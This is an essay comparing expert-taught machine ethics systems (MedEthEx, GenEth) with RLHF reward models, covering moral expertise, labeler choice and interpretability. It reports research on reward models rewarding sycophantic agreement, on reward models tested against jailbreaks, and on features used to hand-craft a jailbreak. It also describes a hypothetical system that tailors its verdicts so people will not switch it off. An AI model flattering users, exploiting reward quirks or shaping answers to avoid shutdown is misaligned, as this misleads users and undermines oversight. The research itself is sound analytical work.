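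The result is not always bad. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the Borda count as favoring consensus candidates and smoothing over sharp disagreement. In the example, 40 labelers rank A last and nobody ranks B last, so someone looking for a compromise might prefer B. But many ethicists would not want to trade a claim like a patient's right to refuse for broader approval, and the usual way of training a reward model doesn't require anyone to decide whether to make that trade.

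Majority rule can also produce cycles. Suppose three equal groups of labelers rank three replies from best to worst as A, B, C, then B, C, A, then C, A, B. Two thirds of the labelers prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A single score for each reply cannot represent this cycle, so the reward model gives all three the same score and predicts an even split for every pair. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that, for general preferences, a cycle somewhere in the data becomes almost certain as the number of labelers grows.

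Real training also departs from the theorem's assumptions. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, citing Dai and Fleisig, notes that unlike in ordinary elections, the possible replies are too many to list and the chatbot that writes them changes during training. The network also has to give similar replies similar scores. So the Borda count is better understood as the rule that training tends toward than as an exact description of any chatbot.

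### What comparisons leave out

Averaging comparisons also hides how much each person has at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. The students who need the grant lose far more than the small convenience the majority gains.

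Changing how a model is trained on the same comparisons cannot fully solve this. Suppose half the users gain 3 units from a piece of information and half lose 1, for an average gain of 1. In another population, half gain 1 unit and half lose 3, for an average loss of 1. Both populations split evenly on whether they want the information, so the comparisons are identical. The Andersons' scores do distinguish a small harm from a severe one, but only because a person has estimated the size of the harm in advance.

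To test the effects of hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on Bai and colleagues' separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. Because the prompt usually revealed which standard applied, they had a language model relabel half the data by the opposite standard. They then tested the reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

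| Reward model | Jailbreaks where it preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy in picking the more helpful reply |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Trained on harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Trained on both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Trained on both, with a range of scores | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The model in the last row uses their proposed remedy, distributional preference learning, which gives each reply a range of possible scores instead of one. The range is wide where the comparisons conflict. The researchers then ranked replies by the bottom of the range, so a reply that was very good by one standard and very bad by the other ranked low. This roughly halved the share of jailbreaks that succeeded and lowered accuracy by 2 percentage points. Using the bottom of the range was essential, because ranking the same model's replies by their average score raised the jailbreak figure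 to 32.1%.

A wide range of scores partly serves the same purpose as GenEth's questions, since it draws attention to replies on which the labelers' standards conflict, but it cannot identify those standards. For the patient with the facial growth, it might show that labelers were divided about trying again, but someone would still have to ask them whether they disagreed about his depression or about how far a doctor should press a patient who has made up his mind.

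## Whose judgments were learned, and why should they count?

Both methods learn from people's verdicts. The Andersons got these verdicts from ethicists. OpenAI and Anthropic got them mainly from contractors, but the companies' own researchers chose the contractors and told them what to look for.

### The case for ethicists

The Andersons thought that ethics takes a lot of study and experience. It can look easy because everyone makes ethical decisions every day, but in their view making such decisions does not by itself make someone an expert.

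They claimed only that ethicists agree on the right action in many particular cases, and that such cases are common in the areas where machines will work. *GENETH* adds that we are more likely to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat one another. For example, two people who disagree about abortion can both think that a robot shouldn't keep nagging a patient about a painkiller he doesn't want.

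The Andersons expected ethicists to settle more of the disputed issues in time, and they wanted machines kept out of those issues until then. This makes their position easier to defend, because someone can doubt that philosophers know the answers to the hardest moral questions and still trust them about the patient with a virus.

Ethicists' expertise matters only when other people would have judged a case differently. The case of the patient who will probably die without an antibiotic may be an example, since many relatives would want the doctor to keep trying. To tell those relatives that they are wrong, the Andersons need a reason to think that ethicists judge better than other people, and agreement among ethicists doesn't provide one.

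### One book and one ethicist

The verdicts in MedEthEx rest on the judgment of three people. Two are Buchanan and Brock, through a ten-page discussion in *Deciding for Others* (1989), their book on making decisions on other people's behalf. The third is Susan Anderson, the project's own ethicist, who also helped design the method. Anderson and colleagues vouch for her views, saying they "reflect a general consensus".

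The Andersons later wrote that they had assumed a consensus among bioethicists on these answers. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, a discussion of their work by other ethicists, says the Andersons claimed universal agreement on the four training cases.

The same paper shows how ethicists can disagree about theory and still agree about machines. It defends a form of utilitarianism in which a machine aims for enough happiness, though not necessarily the most possible, and it argues that Ross's theory distorts a care robot's judgments. Yet it accepts that designers should start with Ross's duties, because these work well when time is short and information is incomplete. The Andersons' method needs only this kind of practical agreement. Whether bioethicists in general would agree on all 18 refusal cases is a factual question that three people can't settle. The answer matters because the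 principle depends heavily on single verdicts, such as the one on the virus patient.

The closest thing to a wider survey was the Ethical Turing Test years later, in which five ethicists disagreed more about this same dilemma than about any other.

### Misselhorn's objections

In *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot*, the philosopher Catrin Misselhorn (2019) regards the Andersons' work as the most detailed and promising attempt to give a care robot moral capacities. But she objects to their reliance on experts because what makes someone an expert is fairly clear in other fields but not in ethics. She connects this with what Rawls called reasonable pluralism, the fact that reasonable people hold incompatible moral views. People in a liberal democracy have a right to choose their own idea of a good life, and she thinks this severely limits what an ethical expert may decide for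 them.

Her other main point rests on normative individualism, the idea that a moral decision must be justifiable in light of the concerns and interests of those it affects. In eldercare these are mostly the residents, their relatives and their caregivers, and the least paternalistic way to find out what matters to them is to ask them. One resident may be glad that the robot checks on him whenever he sits still for long, while another may find this irritating. A robot that has learned only from ethicists has no way to distinguish these two residents. Misselhorn also thinks three duties are too few, because they don't separate physical health from mental well-being and they leave out dignity, bodily integrity and privacy.

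She proposes interviews about which values matter in care, followed by tests of how people weigh them in scenarios. Each robot would present such scenarios to its user during a training period and keep adjusting to the user's answers afterwards. When she wrote, nobody had built such a system.

The Andersons could accept much of this. GenEth already adds a duty whenever its ethicist names a new feature, so it could include privacy. The scores could also vary with the person, so that calling a nurse would count as a smaller violation of autonomy for a resident who wants to be checked on.

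They could also reply that their principle already allows for pluralism. The patient who refuses the antibiotic gets his way because of his faith, whether or not any ethicist shares it. The ethicists decided how much weight a person's own wishes should have, and Misselhorn needs an answer to that question too. A resident, his daughter and his nurse may want different things from the robot, and a designer could not determine whose wishes should prevail by surveying all three.

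The patient with the facial growth is a harder case for Misselhorn. If a robot asked about his values, he might well say that his appearance no longer matters. She discusses this as a problem of adaptive preferences, which are preferences deformed by poverty, oppression or other bad conditions. Her example is old people who feel so useless that they don't think they deserve treatment. She would critically discuss their views with them in interviews and focus groups, with ethicists taking part, rather than let experts overrule them. This could work while designers are choosing the values, but it is less clear how it would help a depressed man answering a robot's questions alone in his room.

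### Does studying ethics make someone a moral expert?

Philosophers were arguing about whose moral judgments should count long before MedEthEx was built. The modern debate usually starts with Peter Singer's short article *Moral Experts* (1972). Singer was responding to philosophers such as C. D. Broad and A. J. Ayer, who held that moral philosophers had no business telling people what to do. He thought moral philosophers had some obvious advantages because they have practice in spotting bad arguments, understand moral concepts, and can spend their working days thinking about moral problems and gathering the relevant facts. None of this guarantees a correct answer, but Singer thought it would be surprising if it didn't help.

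David Archard disagreed in *Why Moral Philosophers Are Not and Should Not Be Moral Experts* (2011). Moral philosophers test their theories against common-sense moral judgments, so in his view they depend on knowledge that ordinary people already have. The procedure that the Andersons took from Rawls also depends on it, and Rawls's competent judges need not be philosophers. A defender of Singer could answer that linguists also start from what ordinary speakers say and still discover things about the language that those speakers didn't know. But linguists have no authority to tell native speakers that they are speaking their language wrongly, and the Andersons want ethicists to have something like that authority.

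Sarah McGrath raised a further problem in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011). We have no independent way to check a moral expert's record. Anyone can check a weather forecast against the weather, but we can check an ethicist's answer about the virus patient only against more moral judgments, our own or somebody else's. This makes Misselhorn's complaint about the missing mark of expertise more precise. It also affects the Andersons' test of MedEthEx, because the answer key consisted of moral judgments too.

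### Order effects among philosophers

Researchers who don't know the right answers can still check whether people's judgments change for reasons that ought to be irrelevant, such as the order in which they read the cases. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* reports that until the early 2010s almost all such experiments used people without philosophical training. Philosophers could therefore reply that experts would do better.

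Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) tested this reply in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*. They presented moral scenarios in varying order to professional philosophers, academics from other fields and people outside universities. Some scenarios were versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can save five people from a runaway vehicle by doing something that kills one. In the "switch" version he diverts the vehicle onto a track where it kills one person, and in the "footbridge" version he pushes someone into its path. Other scenarios paired a drunk driver who kills someone with one who gets home safely, or snatching a life preserver from a drowning person with failing to offer one's own.

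The order in which participants read the cases affected the philosophers' judgments about as much as those of the other two groups. Participants were more likely to judge the switch and footbridge cases alike if they had read the footbridge case first. The order also affected whether philosophers later endorsed the doctrine of double effect, which treats killing someone as a means to an end as worse than killing them as a side effect.

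In a second study, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tried to eliminate the effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, including 104 professors specializing in ethics, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Participants rated two trolley cases on a seven-point scale from extremely good to extremely bad. They also read about a disease expected to kill 800 people and chose between a program that would save 200 for certain and one with a 1/4 chance of saving everyone. Some read the options in terms of lives saved, and others in terms of deaths. People tend to take the safe option when they read about lives saved and to gamble when they read about deaths, although the outcomes are identical.

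Half of the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. The delay made no difference. Order and wording substantially affected philosophers' answers, at least as much as they affected those of other academics. The effects were just as large among people who said they already knew these problems, had held a stable opinion on them or were experts.

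Tobia et al. argue that anyone who treats philosophers' moral intuitions as expert must show that those intuitions are both different from other people's and better. The experiments count against "better" in one respect, but philosophers may still be better in others, such as noticing a relevant fact or following an argument to its end. The experimenters also chose cases that were difficult or well known as puzzles, whereas the Andersons looked for cases with clear answers. The order in which cases were presented changed judgments of the switch case more than judgments of the footbridge case. Its effect may therefore depend on the kind of case, and we cannot assume that it would change an ethicist's view of the virus patient.

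The effect on the doctrine of double effect is a greater worry for the Andersons because their method treats the fit between a principle and the experts' verdicts as support for the principle. If the order of the cases influences both, some of that fit comes from the order. GenEth takes cases one at a time, so a simple precaution would be to have several ethicists enter the same cases in different orders and compare the resulting principles.

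None of this makes contractors better judges, since the experiments found non-philosophers just as easy to sway.

### Who the contractors were

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance platform Upwork and the data-labeling company Scale AI. Ouyang and colleagues report that 19 of the contractors answered a voluntary survey. Among respondents, about 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Roughly three quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree, but none had a doctorate.

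OpenAI screened applicants on how well they flagged sensitive content, ranked several answers to the same prompt, and wrote answers to sensitive questions. It scored the first two tests by how closely applicants agreed with its researchers, who aimed for at least 75% agreement.

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic selected crowdworkers who wrote well and held interesting conversations with the chatbot, rather than selecting for agreement with the researchers. Their hunch was that good writers and conversationalists would also be better judges of helpfulness and harmlessness. They later found that the crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time, which they called poor.

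The next table compares these figures with others from the same line of work. The last row is calculated from the published results of the Ethical Turing Test. It excludes the project's own ethicist and shows how often any two of the other four gave the same answer.

| Who was compared | How often they agreed |
|---|---|
| InstructGPT labelers who produced training data, with each other | 73% |
| InstructGPT labelers who only evaluated the results, with each other | 77% |
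| OpenAI researchers judging summaries, with each other | 73% |
| Anthropic's crowdworkers, with its researchers | 63% |
| Four outside ethicists answering GenEth's questions, with each other | 77% |

By this measure, the ethicists agreed no more than OpenAI's contractors did. But the tasks were very different. The contractors often had to choose between two answers of nearly equal quality, which lowers agreement, while the ethicists answered only 28 questions, most of which the Andersons had picked because they thought the answers were clear. The figures can't show which group would agree more on the same moral cases, but they do suggest that agreement among ethicists is too low to be the main argument for using their judgments.

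The second row is also surprising because the labelers who only did evaluations, whom OpenAI had not screened, agreed with each other slightly more often than the screened labelers did.

### The researchers behind the crowd

The "crowd" behind InstructGPT was a group of contractors, but usually only one of them judged each comparison, because having several people judge it would have cost more. The reward model averages over many labelers across the whole dataset, but for a particular question, such as one about a patient's refusal, the training data may contain only one person's opinion.

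The contractors were also following instructions. OpenAI's researchers wrote them and answered contractors' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. Applicants whose idea of a good answer was very different from the researchers' were less likely to be hired. Since the training instructions put helpfulness first, a contractor who thought honesty mattered more was supposed to set that view aside. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the model reflects the preferences of the contractors, of the researchers who instructed them and, indirectly, of the customers whose prompts OpenAI used.

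Anthropic's looser instructions left more of the judgment to the workers, but Anthropic still decided whom to hire and how many comparisons of each kind to use. Its belief that good writers make good judges is a kind of theory of moral expertise, though Anthropic gave less argument for it than Singer gave for the moral expertise of philosophers.

Such control can be reasonable, because without instructions one contractor might reward jokes and another might penalize every answer longer than a paragraph. But the control weakens the case for RLHF as a democratic alternative to experts. A few dozen contractors are not a representative sample of any population, and the people affected by a chatbot's advice had no say in choosing them. Misselhorn's complaint that the Andersons ignored the people affected also applies to these datasets.

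### PRISM and the choice of population

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) provides data on whether a broader group of labelers would have taught a chatbot something different. The researchers recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the replies. They also recruited samples that match the census for the United Kingdom and the United States. PRISM links every rating to the rater's profile, which includes what they said they wanted from a chatbot.

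Participants in Kirk and colleagues' study could talk about anything in some conversations, but in others they had to choose a subject connected with their values or one that people in their community disagree about. Their choices varied with their age and where they lived. For example, Americans raised abortion more often than people in most other regions did. The ranking of the models also depended on whose ratings were counted, so a company that asks only Americans which of its models is best may pick a different one than if it asked people elsewhere.

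These differences are hard to interpret as moral disagreement. Participants chose their own subjects, so two groups may rate a model differently because they asked it about different things. People within one country also differ a great deal, so adding a few labelers from each country would not capture its views. The participants were people who do online surveys, mostly in English, which leaves out much of the world.

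Researchers can use PRISM to ask who would be unhappy with the result, which the InstructGPT data do not allow, but it can't be used to decide whose ratings ought to count. If most labelers in one country want a doctor to defer to the family and most in another want her to defer to the patient, a developer who pools their ratings has taken a position on medical ethics, even if nobody in the company thought of it that way.

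### When readers compare a chatbot with an ethicist

More recently, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, tested a chatbot's moral advice directly against an expert's. Nine hundred participants rated advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah on 50 dilemmas from *The Ethicist*, Appiah's New York Times column. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate, but their ratings for nuance did not differ significantly.

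The Decoder's headline, *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, overstates these results. The study compared GPT-4o with only one expert, Appiah, and measured what readers thought of the advice. The raters were laypeople, who might miss a flaw that a specialist would catch.

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, addressed that last point by including a panel of academics and clergy with experience in ethics. They tested GPT-4 on 20 of Appiah's dilemmas, all published after its release, and showed it one of his replies so that it could imitate his style. Readers chose the more useful of the two pieces of advice without knowing who had written each.

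| Readers | Share of choices in favor of GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Ethics experts | 55.5% |
| MBA students | 51.3% |
| Laypeople recruited online | 59.6% |

Only the laypeople's preference was statistically significant. Just 11 experts took part in this comparison, and the estimate for them is consistent with choosing GPT-4 anywhere from about a third to three quarters of the time. The study therefore provides no evidence that experts rate the chatbot's advice below Appiah's, but it is too small to show that they rate it as highly.

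In a second experiment, with 642 laypeople, Meincke and colleagues varied what readers knew. People who saw only the dilemma said they would prefer an AI's advice 27.4% of the time. Those who read both pieces of advice with the sources labeled chose the AI's 46.8% of the time, and those who read them without labels chose it 53.7%. The first increase is hard to interpret because the question changed from whose advice people wanted to which advice was more useful. The second is easier to interpret because the texts were identical, so the difference of about 7 percentage points depended only on who readers thought had written them.

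In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett found that language models persuaded participants as much as human advisors did in everyday moral dilemmas, even though participants rated the human advisors as more trustworthy.

Style may explain part of the chatbots' success. In an earlier study, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults rated moral evaluations without knowing whether a person or GPT-4 had written them. They rated GPT-4's higher, but the human texts came from university students. A reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the higher ratings to GPT-4's writing style. Meincke and colleagues reduced this problem by having GPT-4 imitate Appiah, but they acknowledge that their readers still judged the substance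 and the writing together. On a few less emotional dilemmas, such as whether one may move unattended beach gear, people favored the AI less after reading its advice. Appiah told the reader plainly what to do, while the AI was more abstract.

Using approval as the test is also somewhat circular. RLHF trains models to give answers that people prefer, so when readers prefer them, the training has worked as intended, but this doesn't show that the advice is right. *Limitations of Computational Morality* points out that proposals for artificial moral experts assume something like moral expertise is possible. If it is, high ratings are weak evidence that a chatbot or a columnist has it.

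The ratings do count against one argument for ethicists, that people will recognize better moral advice when they see it and will therefore accept the experts' authority. Researchers would learn more if they also asked readers to reconsider their ratings. A reader might prefer the advice the chatbot gave the doctor, then change her mind on learning that the chatbot never asked whether the patient's relatives had put pressure on him. That would be some evidence, by a standard she herself accepts, that the omission mattered.

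## What can people check in a written principle, and what in a learned reward?

People affected by a machine's decision may want to know the reason for it and to correct the decision if the reason is bad. The Andersons designed GenEth so that someone could trace a decision back to the ethicists' verdicts. A reward model provides no such record, so researchers have to reconstruct the reasons for a decision from the model's scores or from the comparisons used to train it.

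### From an action back to a case

Suppose an automated car takes control from a driver who is slightly over the speed limit on an empty road, and he wants to know why. Taking control has duty differentials of (0, 0, −2, 2, 0) for collision, lane, autonomy, speed and harm. These satisfy only one of the five clauses in GenEth's driving principle: Δ speed ≥ 1 and Δ harm ≥ −1. So the car takes control because doing so brings its speed closer to the limit without putting anyone at much greater risk. GenEth links each clause to the training cases that satisfy it, and the only one for this clause is the case of the driver who greatly exceeded the limit for no apparent reason.

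In *GENETH*, the Andersons say that such a case supports the decision by analogy. The driver can reply that the analogy is poor because he was going only a little too fast. If an ethicist agrees, she can enter his situation as a seventh case, with the verdict that he should stay in control. To exclude the reversed case, the program must then raise the speed bound in the clause from 1 to 3, which the racing driver's differential of 4 still meets. It must also relax the speed bound in the last clause from −1 to −3, so that it covers leaving a mildly speeding driver in control.

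This correction could cause a new problem. The speed clause includes a condition about harm only because of the hospital trip, whose reversed case has a speed differential of 2. A speed bound of 3 already excludes that case, so the program may drop the condition. The car would then have a reason to take control from someone driving far above the limit to reach a hospital, while the harm clause would give it a reason to leave the driver in control. Anyone who compares the old and new speed clauses can see that the condition is gone, and can add the fast hospital trip as an eighth case.

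GenEth's interface supports this kind of checking by displaying the clauses in ordinary language, drawing a graph that connects them to the cases and duties, and letting users add, edit or delete cases. Readers can also check the published explanations. *GENETH* matches the swerving driver with the fourth clause and the racing driver with the fifth, but these should be swapped if the clauses are numbered in the order they are printed. A reader can find this mismatch by comparing a few numbers, though the program may just have numbered the clauses differently.

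### What a readable principle can hide

A reader can trace a clause back only as far as the scores, which are people's estimates. In the case where the driver swerves around an object, both actions score +1 for preventing a collision and −1 for staying in the lane, so the ethicist must have assumed that the automated system would also leave the lane and miss the object. If the system would instead steer back into the lane and hit the object, taking control would score −1 for collision and +1 for lane, and the program would have to add a condition about collisions to the clause Δ lane ≥ 1. A reader could not tell from that clause that it depends on an assumption about how the car steers, and would have to go back to the case and question its scores.

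Some bounds reflect the small number of cases more than any ethical judgment. GenEth's last driving clause allows an action to be one point worse for lane-keeping, autonomy, speed and harm, and it sets no bound on collisions. Taken literally, it can rank an action that is worse on all five duties above the alternative, which no ethicist endorsed. MedEthEx's contradictory ranking of the mild drug and the placebo also comes from having too few cases.

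A principle can also be clear but wrong. After one driving case, GenEth's whole principle amounted to never taking control, which would have let the car hit the pedestrian in a later case. A reader can reject this rule at once, but only because she already knows that the car should sometimes take control. But a doctor who shares a mistaken assumption with the ethicists who judged the cases will agree with the resulting clause.

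### Different principles, same verdicts

A principle may fit every case and still not be what makes the verdicts right. In *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, the ethicists Lucas and Comstock describe an imaginary rival to EthEl called HedonMed, whose only duty is to bring about enough happiness. HedonMed has no separate duty to respect autonomy, but it usually lets patients decide because feeling in control of one's life is part of being happy.

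Lucas and Comstock's example is a patient named Edith, who is late in taking a pill that can safely wait for hours. EthEl leaves her alone because a reminder would intrude on her autonomy and achieve nothing, while HedonMed could do the same because a reminder would annoy her and do her no good. Once the delay becomes dangerous, both systems have a reason to remind her. They expect the two systems to give similar verdicts at first, since designers would set the initial values of both from expert judgments. They also describe EthEl as adding up its duty scores. The Andersons' clauses don't work that way, but this doesn't affect the comparison.

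They expect the verdicts to diverge later. As they understand EthEl, it would never override a fully autonomous decision, whereas HedonMed would in the rare cases where the patient's welfare required it. (This describes MedEthEx better than EthEl, whose principle doesn't depend on whether a refusal is fully autonomous.) Both systems could get full marks on an Ethical Turing Test that used only ordinary medication reminders, although EthEl treats respecting a patient's right to decide as a duty in itself and HedonMed treats it as a means to happiness.

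Testing might not reveal the difference for a long time. HedonMed would also predict how people will react and avoid any verdict inhumane enough to make them switch it off, so its answers could keep matching the ethicists' partly for that reason. Reading its one duty is a better check. A doctor who reads it can ask what it implies for the man whose faith forbids the antibiotic that would save his life, before the machine is ever given such a case.

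### A score without a reason

Suppose the doctor wants to know why a reward model scored reply A, which advises her to respect her patient's decision, above reply B, which suggests another conversation. The model returns only the two scores. It has no clause about autonomous refusals for her to look up, and no record of which comparisons produced the scores. Developers could add comparisons that favor B and retrain the model, but they couldn't tell by inspecting the model which other scores would change.

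She can still experiment by rewriting B in A's warmer tone. If B's score rises above A's, tone mattered more than the difference in advice, at least for this pair. Stiennon and colleagues similarly swapped the roles of the people in a summary and checked whether the score fell. Such experiments show how the model responds to one change at a time. To get a more general description, researchers have studied both the comparisons and the models trained on them. A description that fits the comparisons may not fit the model, which may have learned something else that predicts the same choices.

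### What the comparisons reward

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied 15,000 pairs of replies from Bai and colleagues' helpfulness data. They had GPT-4 compare the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as how truthful, assertive or empathetic they were. They then predicted people's choices with the formula

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−s), where s = Σ αᵢφᵢ

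Here φᵢ is 1, 0 or −1, depending on how the two replies compare on feature i, and αᵢ is the weight the researchers estimated for that feature. This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with a readable weighted sum in place of the difference between two network scores.

The formula predicted 71.3% of the choices in pairs that were not used to estimate it. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, predicted about 72%. Agreement with the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the best predictors, though not always the best. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed a reply's chances by more than about 6 percentage points. Researchers use "sycophancy" to mean a chatbot's tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a user who is wrong.

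Similar accuracy doesn't show that the large network learned the 23 weights. If one method is correct on 71.3% of a set of pairs and another on 72%, they could make the same prediction for as few as 43% of the pairs.

Sharma and colleagues therefore also directly tested the reward model Anthropic used to train Claude 2. They wrote prompts in which users stated one of 266 misconceptions, and compared the scores the model gave to different replies. A persuasive reply that agreed with the user scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeable reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeable reply scored higher 45% of the time. The cause of these preferences remains uncertain. For instance, the bare corrections may have scored lower partly because they gave no further details.

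The researchers also shifted these preferences without retraining, by putting a short exchange before each conversation in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. When they used the reward model to pick the best of many candidate replies, adding this exchange made its picks more truthful.

A chatbot should agree with a user who is right, such as a patient who says that an antibiotic won't cure his virus. So when Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) studied three preference datasets in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, they had a language model rate both how agreeable each reply was and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In a check on 299 examples, the model's judgments of whether a reply agreed inappropriately matched the human majority 92% of the time.

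| Dataset | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap | Gap for invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues' data | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena, a public voting site | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment, from five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

The overall gaps are modest, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that they were often largest where agreement was appropriate. They conclude that the data do not support the claim that labelers generally reward flattery. Chatbot Arena voters are an exception for mistaken moral claims.

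They also point out that a dataset full of correct claims could reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model to reward agreement in general. GenEth made the same kind of mistake. In none of its cases would taking control have stopped a driver from leaving the lane for a good reason, so it learned that staying in the lane is always a sufficient reason to take control. A reader can see that the condition is missing from GenEth's principle, whereas someone has to suspect the problem in a reward model and test for it.

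### Turning comparisons back into principles

In Constitutional AI, developers write the principles before training, and a language model uses them to judge replies. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) start instead with the judgments and look for a short list of principles that would reproduce them. A language model first proposes explanations for individual choices, such as "select the more polite output". A program groups similar proposals and keeps one from each group. The language model then judges which reply each principle favors in every comparison, and the program keeps the principles that best match the original choices.

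To test a list of principles, Findeis and colleagues give it to a language model and measure how often the model's choices match people's. In one experiment, they derived principles from 65 comparisons and tested them on 65 others. GPT-4o's choices matched people's about as often with the principles as without them. This shows little about the principles, because most of its choices already matched. The researchers then reversed every choice in the data and derived new principles. GPT-4o matched 27% of the reversed choices without the new principles and 66% with them. When the researchers used 324 comparisons to derive the principles and another 324 to test them, the figures were 34% and 61%.

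The principles therefore carried information about the choices. But GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same reversed principles, so the results also depend on the model used. Findeis and colleagues call their lists a "lossy", non-unique compression of the data, meaning that the lists leave things out and a different list might do as well. The lists summarize people's choices rather than the inner workings of a reward model trained on those choices.

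This method resembles the Andersons' more closely than ordinary RLHF does, because it turns judged examples into readable principles. The main difference is that the list of principles does not settle which should win when they conflict. If one principle favors the more polite reply and another the more truthful one, the outcome depends on a process inside the language model that nobody can read. That process fills the role that Ross gave to considered opinion, which the Andersons had introduced their clauses to avoid relying on.

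### Features that nobody chose in advance

Sharma and colleagues could find only the 23 features they thought to look for. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to discover features automatically. For each pair of replies, the researchers converted both into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and subtracted one list from the other. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that describes data using only a few features at a time, on these differences. It learned 32 features, with about four active in a typical pair. GPT-5 described each feature in words after seeing five examples, and the researchers dropped descriptions that failed to match the feature in other pairs. They then measured how each feature affected a reply's chance of being preferred, after allowing for length.

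| Dataset | What the reply does | Change in its chance of winning, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues' data | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| PRISM | Won't give a personal opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts a definite opinion instead of staying neutral | −8 |
| LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) | Refuses the user's request | −31 |
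| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Gives a definite, unqualified answer | +8 |

Developers who mix these datasets could therefore train a reward model on contradictory preferences about refusing harmful requests. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) separately compared three datasets and found that general arena votes gave almost no encouragement to replies that raise ethical considerations.

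Movva and colleagues also point out that comparisons can reveal a preference only where the two replies differ. If both replies always advise the doctor to respect her patient's decision, no number of comparisons will teach a reward model when she should try again. GenEth's cases have the same limitation.

The 32 features capture much, but not all, of what makes people's choices predictable. On AUC, a measure of prediction where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1, the features averaged 0.672 across seven datasets and a reward model averaged 0.766. The features therefore account for about two-thirds of the reward model's advantage over guessing, and the rest may come from information they miss. The features also come from a separate model's representation of the replies, not from inside the reward model.

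Two further tests make the descriptions more credible. Some labelers explained their choices in writing, and at least one active feature matched the explanation 60.4% of the time, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features. The researchers also used the feature about refusals to find harmful examples in the LMArena data and relabeled them. This improved safety by 37% on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, without reducing overall performance. The second test is stronger because it measures the effect of changing the labels, which a prediction alone can't do. Movva and colleagues still caution that they can't be sure the features caused the labelers' choices.

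### Examining the model itself

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, had ten publicly available reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each vocabulary contains about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens, which are words, word fragments, symbols and pieces of computer code.

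One reward model scored "LOVE" highest and gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words about violence. Another from the same developer scored "freedom" highest and gave its lowest scores mostly to fragments of code, but it also put "homosexuals" near the very bottom. Christian and colleagues suspect that names for minority groups appear too often in the rejected replies in the training data, so the models learned to penalize the names themselves.

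The researchers also compared the models with 1.8 million choices that website visitors had made between people, things and ideas from Wikipedia. On average, a model put two items in the same order as the visitors about 65% of the time, and in the same order as another model about 78% of the time. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, and another preferred "Sports bra".

These rankings are the models' actual outputs, not another model's summary of them, and they cover every one-token answer. But they don't explain the outputs, and developers usually train reward models on long replies, which are very different from one-word answers. A model that ranks "freedom" first might still favor a long reply that pressures the patient.

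Some of the differences between reward models seem to come from the language models they were built on. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), reward models based on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama ranked words about values differently. A reward can therefore contain preferences that no labeler expressed, which makes it harder to trace a score back to a person's judgment.

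Other researchers look inside the network. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* describes using a sparse autoencoder to find internal features that raise or lower the score of a 7-billion-parameter reward model, then using those features to write a "jailbreak" reply by hand. Helping someone predict and exploit a model's scores is a harder test for an explanation than fitting the labelers' choices.

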